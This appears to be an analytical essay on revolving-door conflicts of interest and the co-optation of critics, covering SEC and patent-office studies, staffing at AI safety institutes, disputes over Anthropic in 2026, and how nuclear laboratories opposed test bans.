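The evidence is more favorable for trial lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, traced 336 of them through 284 civil cases over false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31% later joined private law firms. The study measured how tough the lawyers were by the damages the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive.

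Lawyers who went on to firms that often defend clients against the SEC had been tougher on all three measures. A lawyer whose future employer ranked at the 75th percentile for such defence work had won about 28% more in damages than one whose future employer ranked at the median. This supports the human-capital hypothesis, although Tabakovic and Wollmann suggest that defence firms might also hire the prosecutors they would least like to face again.

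Some results suggest the opposite. Among lawyers bound for these specialist firms, those based in Washington were less likely to seek criminal proceedings. Defence firms that employed more former SEC lawyers also won lower damages for their clients. And deHaan and colleagues couldn't see the cases the SEC never brought, where a favour would be easiest to hide.

Federal employees paid above a threshold ($172,400 in 2021) are banned from contacting their old agency for one year after they leave. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs*, examined the records of 22 million federal employees and found that staff in 33 agencies clustered just below the threshold, accepting lower pay to avoid the ban. After the rule began to apply to the SEC in 2014, SEC lawyers above the threshold, whose outside job prospects had just worsened, brought more enforcement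 actions.

The two SEC studies could both be right, even though they seem to disagree, because a lawyer who hopes for a job in a private firm might bring fewer cases and fight harder in the ones she does bring.

Agency heads who go through the revolving door look tougher still. *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway* (Duchin and Wang, 2024) studies the careers of the heads of 50 federal agencies between 2000 and 2022. Agencies issued 53% more enforcement actions a year under revolving-door heads than under others. *Navigating the Revolving Door* (Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang, 2025) defines revolving-door heads as those who worked in the private sector for more than six months both before and after running the agency.

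These agency heads also oversaw more complicated rules. They may simply have been thorough, but complicated rules also make a former official more valuable as a guide to them. Presidents choose most agency heads, so part of the difference in enforcement may reflect what the president wanted.

### Former employers

The SEC also employs accountants who check companies' published accounts. Most of them used to work for one of the Big Four accounting firms, which audit most public companies. *Conflicted Regulators* (Kubic, Toynbee and Silva, 2024) uses the work histories of more than 250 of these accountants and the results of over 19,000 reviews. When accounts contained an error that the company later had to correct, the review team was about 30% less likely to catch it if a member of the team had once worked for the firm that audited those accounts.

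SEC reviewers examining the accounts of their former firm's clients asked fewer questions about the accounting and pushed back less on companies' answers. Toynbee points out in *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* that the effect appeared even though the reviewers had no financial stake and no continuing relationship with the firm. It faded with time but could last several years, whereas the SEC restricts these connections only during a reviewer's first year.

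Toynbee attributes the fading to new professional identities replacing old ones. Another possibility is that a reviewer who trained at Deloitte misses what Deloitte's auditors missed because she learned the same methods. That would not be favouritism, but it would harm the public just as much.

Other studies found little evidence that regulators' former employers affect their work. deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between SEC lawyers who had come from private firms and those who hadn't, though they had only 195 observations for this comparison. Among the Dutch supervisors described earlier, more years in finance were linked to only a tiny drop in performance.

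### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement makes sense once we ask who would notice a soft decision.

| Officials | Who could notice a soft decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Patent examiners | Almost nobody | Lenient to future employers |
| SEC accountants | Nobody, unless the company later corrects its accounts | Miss more errors at clients of their old firm |
| Credit analysts | Investors, once a rating proves wrong | Accurate overall, but generous to a future employer |
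| SEC trial lawyers | Judges, journalists and opposing lawyers | Mostly tougher |
| Heads of agencies | Congress, journalists and the public | Tougher |

A supervisor has to approve a junior patent examiner's decisions, but Tabakovic and Wollmann describe this as mostly a rubber stamp, because supervisors are busy and have targets to meet. The law firm knows who made the decision because the examiner's name is on the cover sheet. The examiner can therefore do a favour that the firm notices and her agency doesn't. A trial lawyer, by contrast, works in front of the firms that might hire her, and weak work would put them off.

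This explanation fits the studies, but nobody has tested it directly. The officials also differ in other ways, including what their future employers want. For example, a law firm may need a good litigator, while a bank may want a friendly rating.

Testers at an AI institute look for ways around a model's safeguards, and they also decide which tests to run and how to describe the results. A tester who finds a way around the safeguards earns credit with her colleagues and with the companies, which need people who can do that. The same tester might leave an awkward test out of the plan or describe strong evidence as "some evidence", and few people would know.

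The patent study found that examiners were most lenient when firms were hiring heavily, which is a concern because frontier AI companies have been growing very fast. Examiners were also lenient toward firms that were only potential employers. A tester who could plausibly work for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind might therefore go easy on all three. If so, comparing her reports on different companies would not reveal her leniency.

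### Moves in and out of the AI institutes

Several leaders of Britain's AI Security Institute came from companies whose models it tests. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, used to lead OpenAI's governance team. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, the research director, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The interim director, Adam Beaumont, came from the intelligence agency GCHQ.

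The accounting study suggests that recruits like these may be slower to see flaws in a former employer's work. But none of the officials in these studies had joined a regulator because they were worried about the industry's products, as some AI researchers do. Some people also leave a company because they distrust it. The institute has published findings that reflected badly on models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

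Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became the institute's chair in June 2023, when it was still a taskforce. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* lists four investments that fell within the institute's scope: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. He sold his stakes in the first three, and also one in Faculty, which he didn't have to sell. He sold at prices from the date of his appointment, so he gained nothing from later events. He also arranged to make no personal profit from Stability AI. Selling his Anthropic stake probably cost him a great deal, since Anthropic has become a trillion-dollar company.

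Hogarth remained a partner at the investment firm Plural. He agreed to take no part in the firm's decisions about companies directly within the institute's scope, to stay out of government purchases from companies he had a stake in, and not to share confidential information.

The American institute has lost a director to a company it tests. Elizabeth Kelly, its first head, stepped down soon after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025 and later joined Anthropic to run what the company calls beneficial deployments, according to Goldman (2026), in *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*. The institute signed its testing agreement with Anthropic while she was in charge, but it signed one with OpenAI at the same time, and the change of president was reason enough for her to leave. Her move shows that officials can reasonably expect such jobs, but it isn't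 evidence that she did Anthropic any favours.

In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the same body, now called CAISI, but he lasted only days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that he was still onboarding when the department chose Chris Fall, a scientist who had served in the first Trump administration. MeriTalk cites a Washington Post report that officials asked Burns to resign once the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic.

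The administration was then in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models, so officials may have been motivated more by politics than by concern about leniency. Whatever the motive, rejecting people because they have worked at a frontier company excludes many of those who know best how these models work. Fall left after three months, and the head of CAISI's parent agency took over as acting director.

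The most public dispute so far concerned Matt Clifford, who wrote Britain's AI action plan and had advised the prime minister on AI. He was the founding chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk science. ARIA doesn't oversee AI companies, but much of the research it funds involves AI. On September 2, 2026, Anthropic announced that Clifford was joining as managing director of international affairs, handling its dealings with governments outside North America. He planned to remain chair of ARIA.

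Officials had known since July 31. The science minister later told Parliament that they had assessed the conflict and agreed safeguards in August, including that Clifford would stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic (McDonald, 2026). Two days after the announcement, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the government. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest" and asked whether a conflict could ever be too serious for recusal to solve.

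Clifford decided to resign on September 6. He said he wanted to make sure the new job didn't become "a distraction" from ARIA's work (Times Higher Education, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*, 2026). The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out. *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) observes that both versions fit the same facts.

He was to stay until November 6 while the government looked for a successor. During those two months, ARIA could not agree to any partnerships with Anthropic and had to report to the department every two weeks on how it was using the safeguards. McDonald expressed confidence in these terms but didn't say when a conflict would be too serious for recusal to resolve.

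### Cooling-off periods, recusal and divestment

A cooling-off period temporarily bars people from certain jobs, or from certain contacts and decisions after they change jobs. It would often apply to people who leave government for large companies. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) reports that 495 of 6,430 directors and senior executives at large American companies had worked in government, and that more than a third of those 495 had waited less than two years before joining.

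However, a longer wait may achieve very little. Kalmenovitz and colleagues built a model of the federal workforce to compare policies. Extending the one-year restriction to two years reduced leniency by 0.5% and the supply of staff by 0.13%, partly because people could still avoid the rule by staying below the pay threshold. Doubling the chance of catching and reprimanding lenient officials reduced leniency by 50% and the supply of staff by 4.1%. For each 1% of staff lost, the policies reduced leniency by

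0.5 / 0.13 ≈ 3.8% (longer restriction)

50 / 4.1 ≈ 12.2% (better detection)

On these figures, better detection achieves about three times as much for the same loss of staff. At an institute with a hundred technical staff, a 4.1% loss would be about four people. The actual loss could be larger, because AI researchers have far better-paid alternatives than most federal employees.

Kempf suggests barring analysts only from joining firms they have recently rated, because a ban on joining any bank would give them less reason to work hard. This works less well in AI, where a tester who has spent two years at a government institute may have tested models from every frontier company. The narrow ban would then be nearly as broad as a full one.

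The case for a short ban on lobbying former colleagues is stronger. Emery and Faccio report in *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* that companies were more likely to win government contracts after appointing a regulator who had left within the past two years. They attribute this to the regulator's knowledge, but the simpler contracts among these were also more likely to need renegotiation, at the government's expense. A ban would let a former official do research at an AI company but not lobby her former colleagues. It would restrict someone like Clifford much more, since his new job is to deal with governments.

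Oversight bodies usually handle the conflicts of interest of people who arrive from industry through recusal, which means keeping them out of the affected decisions. The SEC accountants' bias shows two weaknesses in this approach. It extended to their old firm's clients, which a rule about the firm itself wouldn't cover, and it outlasted the one-year restriction. A former OpenAI researcher who is recused from work on OpenAI's models might still design the tests that her institute runs on every company's models. If her time at OpenAI shaped which dangers she takes seriously, recusal won't keep that from influencing the tests.

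Recusal also removes the person who best understands a company's systems. An institute with twenty people from one company could spare a few, but an institute with two might have nobody left who knows how that company trains its models. The SEC has a similar problem because the six largest accounting firms audit more than 90% of major listed companies. NACD's *Who Benefits from a Revolving Door* explains that the SEC therefore has to recruit from a small number of firms. Kubic thinks a recusal period longer than a year could improve the SEC's reviews, but Toynbee warns in McCombs School of Business' *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight* that a fixed cutoff might be hard to apply with limited staff.

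A mixed team might make better use of scarce people. The former employee could explain the company's systems and suggest where to look, and a colleague with no tie to the company could choose the tests and write the conclusions.

Divestment removes financial conflicts of interest more completely than either of these rules. Hogarth's terms are a good model because fixing the price at the date of appointment removed any financial reason to hope the companies would do well. A researcher who leaves Anthropic for a government institute this winter might be unable to sell all her shares until the lock-up ends. She could still agree to give up any later gain, as Hogarth did with Stability AI. But selling shares wouldn't remove a bias like the accountants', which didn't depend on a financial stake.

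### How to measure leniency at an institute

No published study yet measures whether staff at an AI institute go easy on past or future employers. Existing records are probably too thin. CAISI had completed just over 40 evaluations by May 2026. If testers report a serious flaw in a share p of evaluations, then to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two groups of evaluations, a researcher needs roughly this many in each:

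n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

If testers find a serious flaw about half the time, detecting a difference of 10 percentage points takes about 400 evaluations in each group. With 20 in each, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 45 points or more.

An institute could get much more data from the same people by adapting the experiment suggested earlier for safety reviewers. It would plant known flaws in transcripts of old model tests, remove anything that identified the model, label each transcript at random with a company's name, and ask staff to find the flaws. For staff who used to work at Anthropic, the measure would be

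leniency = (A − B) − (C − D)

where A is the share of flaws they catch under other companies' labels, B is the share they catch under Anthropic's label, and C and D are the same two shares for staff who never worked there. Suppose former employees catch 70% and 50%, and everyone else catches 68% and 64%. Leniency is then 20 − 4 = 16 points. Subtracting the second gap matters because anyone might look less hard at a company with a good reputation for safety.

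If a hundred testers each read 20 transcripts, and a quarter of the testers had worked at Anthropic, the experiment could detect leniency that lowered the former employees' detection rate by roughly 15 percentage points. An effect as large as the one among SEC accountants would lower a 70% detection rate to 49%, so the experiment would probably find it. However, testers might recognise a model by its style, and the transcripts can't show whether someone would have left out an awkward test.

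Measuring the influence of future employers would take longer. The institute could assign staff to companies' models at random, roughly as the patent office does with applications, and keep their test plans and first drafts. Several years later, researchers could check who had left for which company and whether those people had planned easier tests for that company. They could also check whether any gap grew when the companies were hiring most. To find out whether testers go easy on every company, the institute could give the same planted flaws to academics who don't want to work in the industry.

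Staff would have to agree to all this in advance. Knowing that any transcript might contain a planted flaw could make them more careful with the real ones. This would distort the measurement slightly but raise the chance of catching leniency, the change that helped most in Kalmenovitz and colleagues' model.

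## Co-optation of critics

Co-optation means absorbing critics into an institution so that they no longer threaten it. A company that hires one of its critics gains her knowledge and may also end her public criticism. She may be as worried as ever, but raise her worries only in meetings that outsiders never hear about.

### The Tennessee Valley Authority

The sociologist Philip Selznick made the idea famous in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), a study of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA). Congress had created the TVA in 1933 to control floods, generate electricity and improve farming in a poor part of the South. Private power companies fought it, so the agency badly needed local allies, and its leaders promised to work through local institutions wherever they could.

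Selznick found that co-optation at the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) took two forms. In formal co-optation, an institution shares responsibility but not power. For example, farmers joined local associations that helped run the TVA's fertiliser trials, but officials made the important decisions. In informal co-optation, an institution cedes real power to an outside interest, usually without admitting it. The TVA handed its farm programme to the state agricultural colleges, which had close ties to the American Farm Bureau Federation, a lobby that mostly served better-off farmers.

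These allies changed what the TVA did. It had planned to keep wide strips of land around its reservoirs in public ownership, for conservation and recreation, but gave way when its own agricultural staff opposed the policy. The same staff sided with the Farm Bureau against other federal agencies, including one that helped poor tenant farmers. In return, the TVA gained powerful local defenders for its electricity programme.

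People who use the term today often forget that co-optation can also change the organisation doing it, as when the TVA absorbed the farm lobby and its own goals changed. *Power Relations across Organizations and Fields* (2021), for instance, summarises co-optation as inviting others to share power while keeping one's own. In a talk fifty years after the book, reprinted as *On Sustaining Research Agendas* (2015), Selznick warned against letting co-optation compromise too many of an organisation's aims. *Power Plays*, a later study of the TVA, offers a rival history that puts more weight than Selznick did on open conflict and "ruthless domination".

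If Selznick is right, safety researchers who join an AI company might both change it and be changed by it. But investors, suppliers of computing power and government customers also have things the company needs, and they may win more real influence than a researcher with a seat on an advisory board.

### Acceptance with and without gains

Another sociologist, William Gamson, checked how often critics who win acceptance gain nothing else. For *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), he sampled 53 American groups that had challenged powerful opponents between 1800 and 1945. He recorded whether each group's opponents came to accept it as a legitimate spokesman for its cause, and whether the people it spoke for gained new advantages.

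| | New advantages | No new advantages |
|---|---|---|
| **Acceptance** | Full response: 20 groups | Co-optation: 5 groups |
| **No acceptance** | Pre-emption: 6 groups | Collapse: 22 groups |

Of the 25 groups that won acceptance, 20 also won new advantages, compared with 6 of the other 28. This suggests that acceptance is not usually a trick, though it may not have caused the gains, because a strong group was likely to win both. The sample also included trade unions, for which recognition by an employer led directly to bargaining over wages, whereas a safety researcher who gets a job at an AI company has nothing comparable to negotiate.

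Gamson also found that only one of the 16 groups that tried to remove their opponents won new advantages, compared with 25 of the other 37. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to shut down the AI companies, although a campaign for a pause asks for less.

Real cases can be messier than the table. In *Weak Coffee* (2012), the sociologist Daniel Jaffee describes what happened when large companies joined the fair-trade movement, which certifies coffee from small farmers who receive a guaranteed minimum price. Starbucks agreed to sell fair-trade coffee in 2000, shortly before activists planned to protest at its shops. Farmers gained customers, but the certifiers came to depend on big companies with little interest in strict rules. Jaffee argues that companies co-opt this sort of movement mainly by weakening its standards. In 2011 the main American certifier announced that it was leaving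 the international fair-trade system because it also wanted to certify coffee from large plantations, the competitors that the movement had set out to protect small farmers from.

The farmers made real gains while the label came to mean less. AI safety frameworks are even easier to dilute because AI companies write the standards themselves.

### How critics keep their leverage

The political scientist Markus Holdo thinks scholars are too quick to expect co-optation. Holdo and Bengtsson explain in *Non-Cooptation as Strategy* that critics absorbed by an institution no longer look independent, so they lose legitimacy and become politically irrelevant. An institution that wants to benefit from their credibility would therefore do better to leave them independent. *Power Games* (Holdo, 2020) argues that co-optation may often be a poor strategy even for elites who care only about keeping power.

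AI companies have a selfish reason to tolerate independent evaluators, since a favourable report from a group that could never publish an unfavourable one would reassure nobody. But evaluators only have to look independent to provide that reassurance, and outsiders can find it hard to tell whether they really are.

Whether critics get anything real depends on what the institution would lose without them. It has reason to make a concession when

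cost of the concession < added chance that refusing makes the critic leave × damage if she leaves

Suppose a concession would do a company 10 units of damage, and the public departure of a respected adviser would do it 40. If refusing adds a 10% chance that she leaves, the expected damage from refusing is 4, so the company will refuse. If it adds a 50% chance, the expected damage is 20, so the company will concede.

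A critic's resignation does more damage if she has an outside base, such as members or readers who would follow her out. Income from elsewhere makes it easier for her to leave. The company must also believe that she would go, which is more likely if she has another job waiting or has said in public what would make her resign. The Farm Bureau had members across the valley, money from their dues, and friends in Congress. The farmers on the TVA's committees had none of these as committee members, which may be why only the Farm Bureau got real power.

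By the same reasoning, unvested shares weaken a safety researcher's bargaining position even if they don't affect her judgment, because her managers know what she would give up by leaving. Once she resigns, she can no longer use the threat of resigning. Leike's departure from OpenAI embarrassed the company, but afterwards he could no longer bargain with it from inside.

### What AI safety advocates gained

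AI safety advocates have won a great deal of acceptance. AI companies have given them jobs, a board seat at OpenAI and places on the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board. Company leaders have also adopted their vocabulary. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Four of Anthropic's co-founders signed it, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). Nolan reports that even Anthropic's IPO prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

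Ordinary employees speak up too. By late July 2026, 1,134 people had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement by staff of frontier AI companies. They included 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google. Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist also signed, so signing hardly meant defying management. Even so, 267 people signed anonymously.

The companies' conduct has changed less evenly. The table applies Gamson's categories to four of the advocates' requests. These judgments are rough, and Gamson classified whole groups rather than single requests.

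| Request | Acceptance | Change in conduct | Closest category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Jobs for testers | Leading companies test new models and have added safeguards | Full response |
| Outside checks | Agreements with evaluators and government institutes | Checks take place, mostly on the companies' terms | Between full response and co-optation |
| A promise to pause | A commitment in Anthropic's 2023 policy | Anthropic dropped the unilateral commitment in 2026 | Co-optation |
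| A ban on AI that improves itself | Warnings about the danger, but no agreement to a ban | None so far | Collapse |

Gamson asked whether opponents accepted a group, so a company that repeats a group's warnings but ignores the group would not count. AI companies treat PauseAI this way, while employing many safety researchers whose demands are milder.

Outside assessments also show a mixed record. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) concluded that even the best companies lacked concrete safeguards and independent oversight, and urged them to move beyond general statements about existential safety. In the next edition (July 2026), OpenAI led on risk assessment because of its broader set of tests and more outside testing. But the same edition noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all gradually reversed earlier bans on military use.

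The institute campaigns on AI risk, and companies dispute its methods. Mistral, which came last in 2026, told Axios that the index penalises developers who publish their models' weights and let customers add their own safety controls.

Some of the gains might have come without any advocates, since a model that helps criminals is bad for business. The advocates inside may also have prevented harms that nobody outside knows about. Gamson studied his groups decades later, when it was much clearer what each had won.

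### The break with Anthropic

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They accused the company of warning about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, while racing to achieve it first. They also accused it of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, weakening its safety pledges, and lobbying for regulation that served its own interests.

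Three years earlier, Anthropic's leaders had signed the same nonprofit's statement on extinction. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, warning of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". His warning is close to an accusation of capture, because it describes people who believe what they say, while the charge about safety branding sounds more like an accusation of hypocrisy.

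The statement had more than 1,000 signers by November 24, according to the Center's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The signers included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and leaders of PauseAI, as well as people who want AI built as fast as possible.

On the day of the IPO, more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters, and police arrested about four, according to KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026). Some protesters demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement, and Coxon, the former Anthropic researcher, spoke to the crowd. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) reports that on December 2, Elliot Callender, a 22-year-old protester, was on the tenth day of a hunger strike there. Pho also sees a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates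 say the danger is and how willing they are to take drastic measures.

Anthropic generally answers its critics by saying that it has tried to start "a race to the top on safety". A spokesperson told Nolan that the company wants to show it can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, so that other companies have to compete on safety too. OpenAI's lead on risk assessment gives this some support. But the critics mainly objected to building self-improving AI at all, and a company can test its models well while still building it.

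Nate Soares, the president of MIRI and one of the signers, argues this point in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026). He isn't sure whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because you think you can do it more safely than others, but he is sure that anyone who does so must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it. He also criticises an interview in which Dario Amodei suggested that Coxon wasn't mainly worried about Anthropic. Coxon denied this almost immediately. When Coxon resigned, he said that both Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, cared more about beating competitors than about safety, according to Fortune (2026).

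### Who was free to leave

The November break rules out that AI companies had co-opted the whole safety movement. It is much weaker evidence about people inside the companies, because most of the prominent signers never worked at Anthropic. Universities pay many of them, and groups such as MIRI and PauseAI have their own supporters. This independent income and outside support made it easier for them to criticize the companies.

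Some critics who have never worked at Anthropic still have interests that could bias their views of it. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which benefits when people choose open models over Anthropic's closed ones. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, which competes directly with Anthropic, and Hendrycks has been a safety adviser to xAI. Their criticism may still be right despite these interests.

Former insiders are more informative. Gretchen Krueger, a former OpenAI researcher, signed, as did Geoffrey Irving, who had gone from AI companies to Britain's AI Security Institute. Years inside these institutions didn't stop them from criticising a leading AI company, though neither was criticising a former employer.

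None of the roughly 90 people named on the statement's website lists a past job at Anthropic. Coxon has criticised the company openly, but he worked there for only four months. We would expect this if co-optation worked on those who stayed longer, but equally if former staff mostly think Anthropic does more good than harm, or if they agree with some of the charges but won't sign a statement that calls the whole company reckless. Friendship and money could also keep some of them quiet.

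Hubinger's case shows how a critic can be candid and still pose little threat. He publicly admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet, but he stayed, and his presence may reassure people that the company can hear bad news. He may well do more good there than he could outside. To tell whether he has been co-opted, we would need to know what the company has done differently because of him.

The critics may also have left when leaving put much less pressure on Anthropic than it once would have. When Anthropic still recruited mostly from the AI safety community, it could have lost the people it needed most after a public break. By November 2026 it had grown far beyond that community. The break may yet hurt its recruitment or its standing with governments, but it did not deter investors, and Anthropic raised over $81 billion the day after the statement appeared.

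Former employees will provide a better test when the lock-up on their shares ends. If more of them begin criticising Anthropic by name once they have sold, money was probably holding some of them back, but if not, loyalty or agreement is the more likely explanation for their silence.

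## Nuclear weapons laboratories and the test ban

Most of what AI insiders have claimed about their technology is too recent to check. From the 1950s to the early 1990s, American nuclear weapons designers told one president after another that the country could not safely stop exploding test bombs. The United States stopped in 1992, so their claim can now be compared with more than thirty years of experience.

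### What the laboratories did

The Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico and the Livermore laboratory in California designed US nuclear weapons. The University of California managed both for the government. Designers exploded prototypes until they had settled on a design, and factories elsewhere then made the weapons. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who studied Livermore, therefore writes in the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works* that the laboratory's main product was nuclear tests.

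A comprehensive test ban would have forbidden all nuclear explosions, including those underground, making new designs very hard to develop and removing the most direct check on old ones. Warheads sit in storage for decades while their explosives and plutonium age, and suppliers stop making the parts. Because the relevant data were secret, a president who wanted to know whether the weapons would stay reliable without tests had to ask scientists at the weapons laboratories, who would lose much of their work if the answer was yes.

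### Opposition to a full ban, 1957 to 1963

In 1957 the physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence urged President Eisenhower not to suspend nuclear testing. According to DeWitt (1983), a physicist who had spent 26 years at Livermore, they argued that the Soviet Union could cheat by testing in secret. They also said that further American tests would produce "clean" bombs, without fallout, within seven years, but there were still none when DeWitt wrote.

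The worry about cheating depended on decoupling, setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity to muffle its effect on the surrounding rock. One study from the laboratories suggested that a 300-kiloton explosion could look like a 1-kiloton one. (A kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT.) By 1983 the head of Livermore's verification work was claiming a factor of 50 instead of 300, so that 10 kilotons might look like 0.2. Two seismologists outside the laboratories thought that the Soviet Union could hide explosions of two or three kilotons at most if it allowed 15 monitoring stations on its territory.

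John F. Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev both wanted to ban all nuclear tests. But the United States asked for seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and Khrushchev had offered two or three. In 1963 they settled for a treaty that allowed underground tests to continue. *The Test Ban Challenge* (Burr, 2010), a collection of declassified documents, attributes the failure to agree on a full ban to the dispute over verification, while DeWitt gives the laboratories more of the blame. Both could be right, since the laboratories' studies made a ban look harder to verify.

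### The directors' meeting with Carter

Jimmy Carter took office in 1977 wanting to ban all nuclear tests, and his negotiators persuaded the Soviets to accept a ban with no end date. By then, as Kincade describes in *Banning nuclear tests*, the emphasis of the debate had shifted from whether the United States could detect cheating to whether its own weapons would stay reliable without testing.

The State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee and Presidential Review Committee* records a White House meeting in May 1978. General David Jones, speaking for the military chiefs, opposed the test ban treaty partly because the laboratory directors had said they couldn't maintain adequate confidence in the weapons without testing. He acknowledged that the directors had been talking about a permanent ban, whereas the meeting was about a temporary one. Harold Brown,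 the defence secretary, wanted the government to plan on resuming tests after the temporary ban. He said this would help the laboratories keep their staff and require the ban's supporters to prove that it should continue. Everyone agreed that permitting even tiny explosions would be "useful for maintaining the laboratories".

Preserving the laboratories had become a policy goal. This was reasonable if the country depended on their judgment, but it also made that judgment harder to question. The Federation of American Scientists, which supported the ban, disputed the laboratories' leaders' view that the facilities had to stay open indefinitely.

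On May 20, Carter decided on a five-year test ban. That summer James Schlesinger, the energy secretary, took Harold Agnew, the director of Los Alamos, and Roger Batzel, the director of Livermore, to see the president. Agnew told Mulkin, in *The View from San Diego*, that they talked for almost two hours and "turned Carter around", and he cited the number of enemies they made as evidence.

The documents support a smaller claim, that the directors probably helped to weaken the ban but didn't defeat it alone. Brzezinski's *Draft Presidential Directive/NSC*, which Carter initialled, cut the ban to three years. Under it, Carter would also tell the Senate that he intended to resume testing afterwards unless studies showed that it was unnecessary. But in September, according to Burr, Carter was still inclined to go ahead with the three-year treaty. His advisers feared that it would endanger another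 arms treaty in the Senate, and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan neither treaty had a chance.

In August 1978 three other experts told Carter the opposite. Norris Bradbury had directed Los Alamos for 25 years, Carson Mark had led its theoretical division for 26, and Richard Garwin had been a consultant there since 1950. They wrote that inspection and repair could keep the weapons reliable, and that resolving the problems found by inspection had almost never required a nuclear test. Batzel insisted a month later that the credibility of the American deterrent "cannot be assured for long without nuclear testing".

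### Dissenters at Livermore

DeWitt thought the laboratories were protecting their business. He quoted a general who had described the weapons programme to Congress as a corporation with 35,000 employees, a "product line" of warheads and a need for more underground tests. Livermore alone had over 7,000 staff. DeWitt also suspected that the designers had made their bombs so delicate because nobody had ever required them to prepare for a ban.

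He didn't think his colleagues were dishonest. When officials in Washington accused the Soviet Union of exceeding an agreed limit on the size of underground tests, people at the laboratories didn't believe it. A senior Livermore physicist wrote that classified documents showed no evidence of cheating. The accusation would have helped the case for more American tests, so scientists who cared only about testing would have had good reason not to dispute it.

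Another dissenter, the weapons designer Ray Kidder, asked a University of California advisory committee in 1982 to settle whether the reliability of nuclear weapons depended on tests. After some months, the university refused to let the committee take up the question. In 1987, five congressmen and a senator asked Livermore to let Kidder study the question. Batzel agreed, but also had George Miller, who ran the laboratory's defence work, prepare a separate report.

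Miller, Brown and Alonso (1987), in *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability*, argued that nuclear testing had to continue. A third of the designs that had entered service since 1958 had later needed nuclear tests to resolve problems, and in three-quarters of those cases a nuclear test had revealed the problem. Two recent warheads had produced smaller explosions than experienced designers predicted, and nobody could explain why. Without tests, designers' judgment might fade in as little as three to five years, as Miller and colleagues thought it had during the testing pause from 1958 to 1961. Preparation could slow this decline but not stop it.

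Kidder examined the same 14 troubled designs for *Maintaining the US stockpile of nuclear weapons*. He concluded that their history had "little if any relevance" to the weapons in service in 1987. He thought the United States could rebuild those weapons reliably without testing them, and he recommended a programme to prepare for this.

### The bargain of 1993

In *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing*, Miller (2025) quotes his March 1992 warning to Congress that further limits on testing would be "imprudent". By then the Soviet Union had collapsed and the United States no longer needed new warheads. Later that year President George H. W. Bush reluctantly signed a moratorium that allowed up to 15 more tests before a permanent ban.

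Hazel O'Leary, Bill Clinton's energy secretary, worried that those 15 tests would lead to many more. In May 1993 she called the laboratory directors to Washington for two days to make their case. They brought a full-size model of a bomb, cut in half. She had also invited three physicists who favoured a ban, including Kidder and Frank von Hippel of Princeton, who got his security clearance in a day so that he could attend.

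Gusterson interviewed ten people who were there. Their accounts differ, but all ten say it went badly for the directors. On the second afternoon, one director volunteered that the laboratories could keep the weapons reliable without tests if they got the same resources they'd had for testing.

The result was the stockpile stewardship programme, which studies the weapons through simulations and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. It initially cost $4.5 billion a year and later more than $8 billion. It paid for some of the world's fastest computers and the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser at Livermore. Within a decade, Livermore had gone from insisting that tests were essential to saying that they weren't. Kidder and Garwin criticised the new programme too. Kidder had wanted the government to replace old warheads with identical copies, but the laboratories were changing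 the warheads as they refurbished them.

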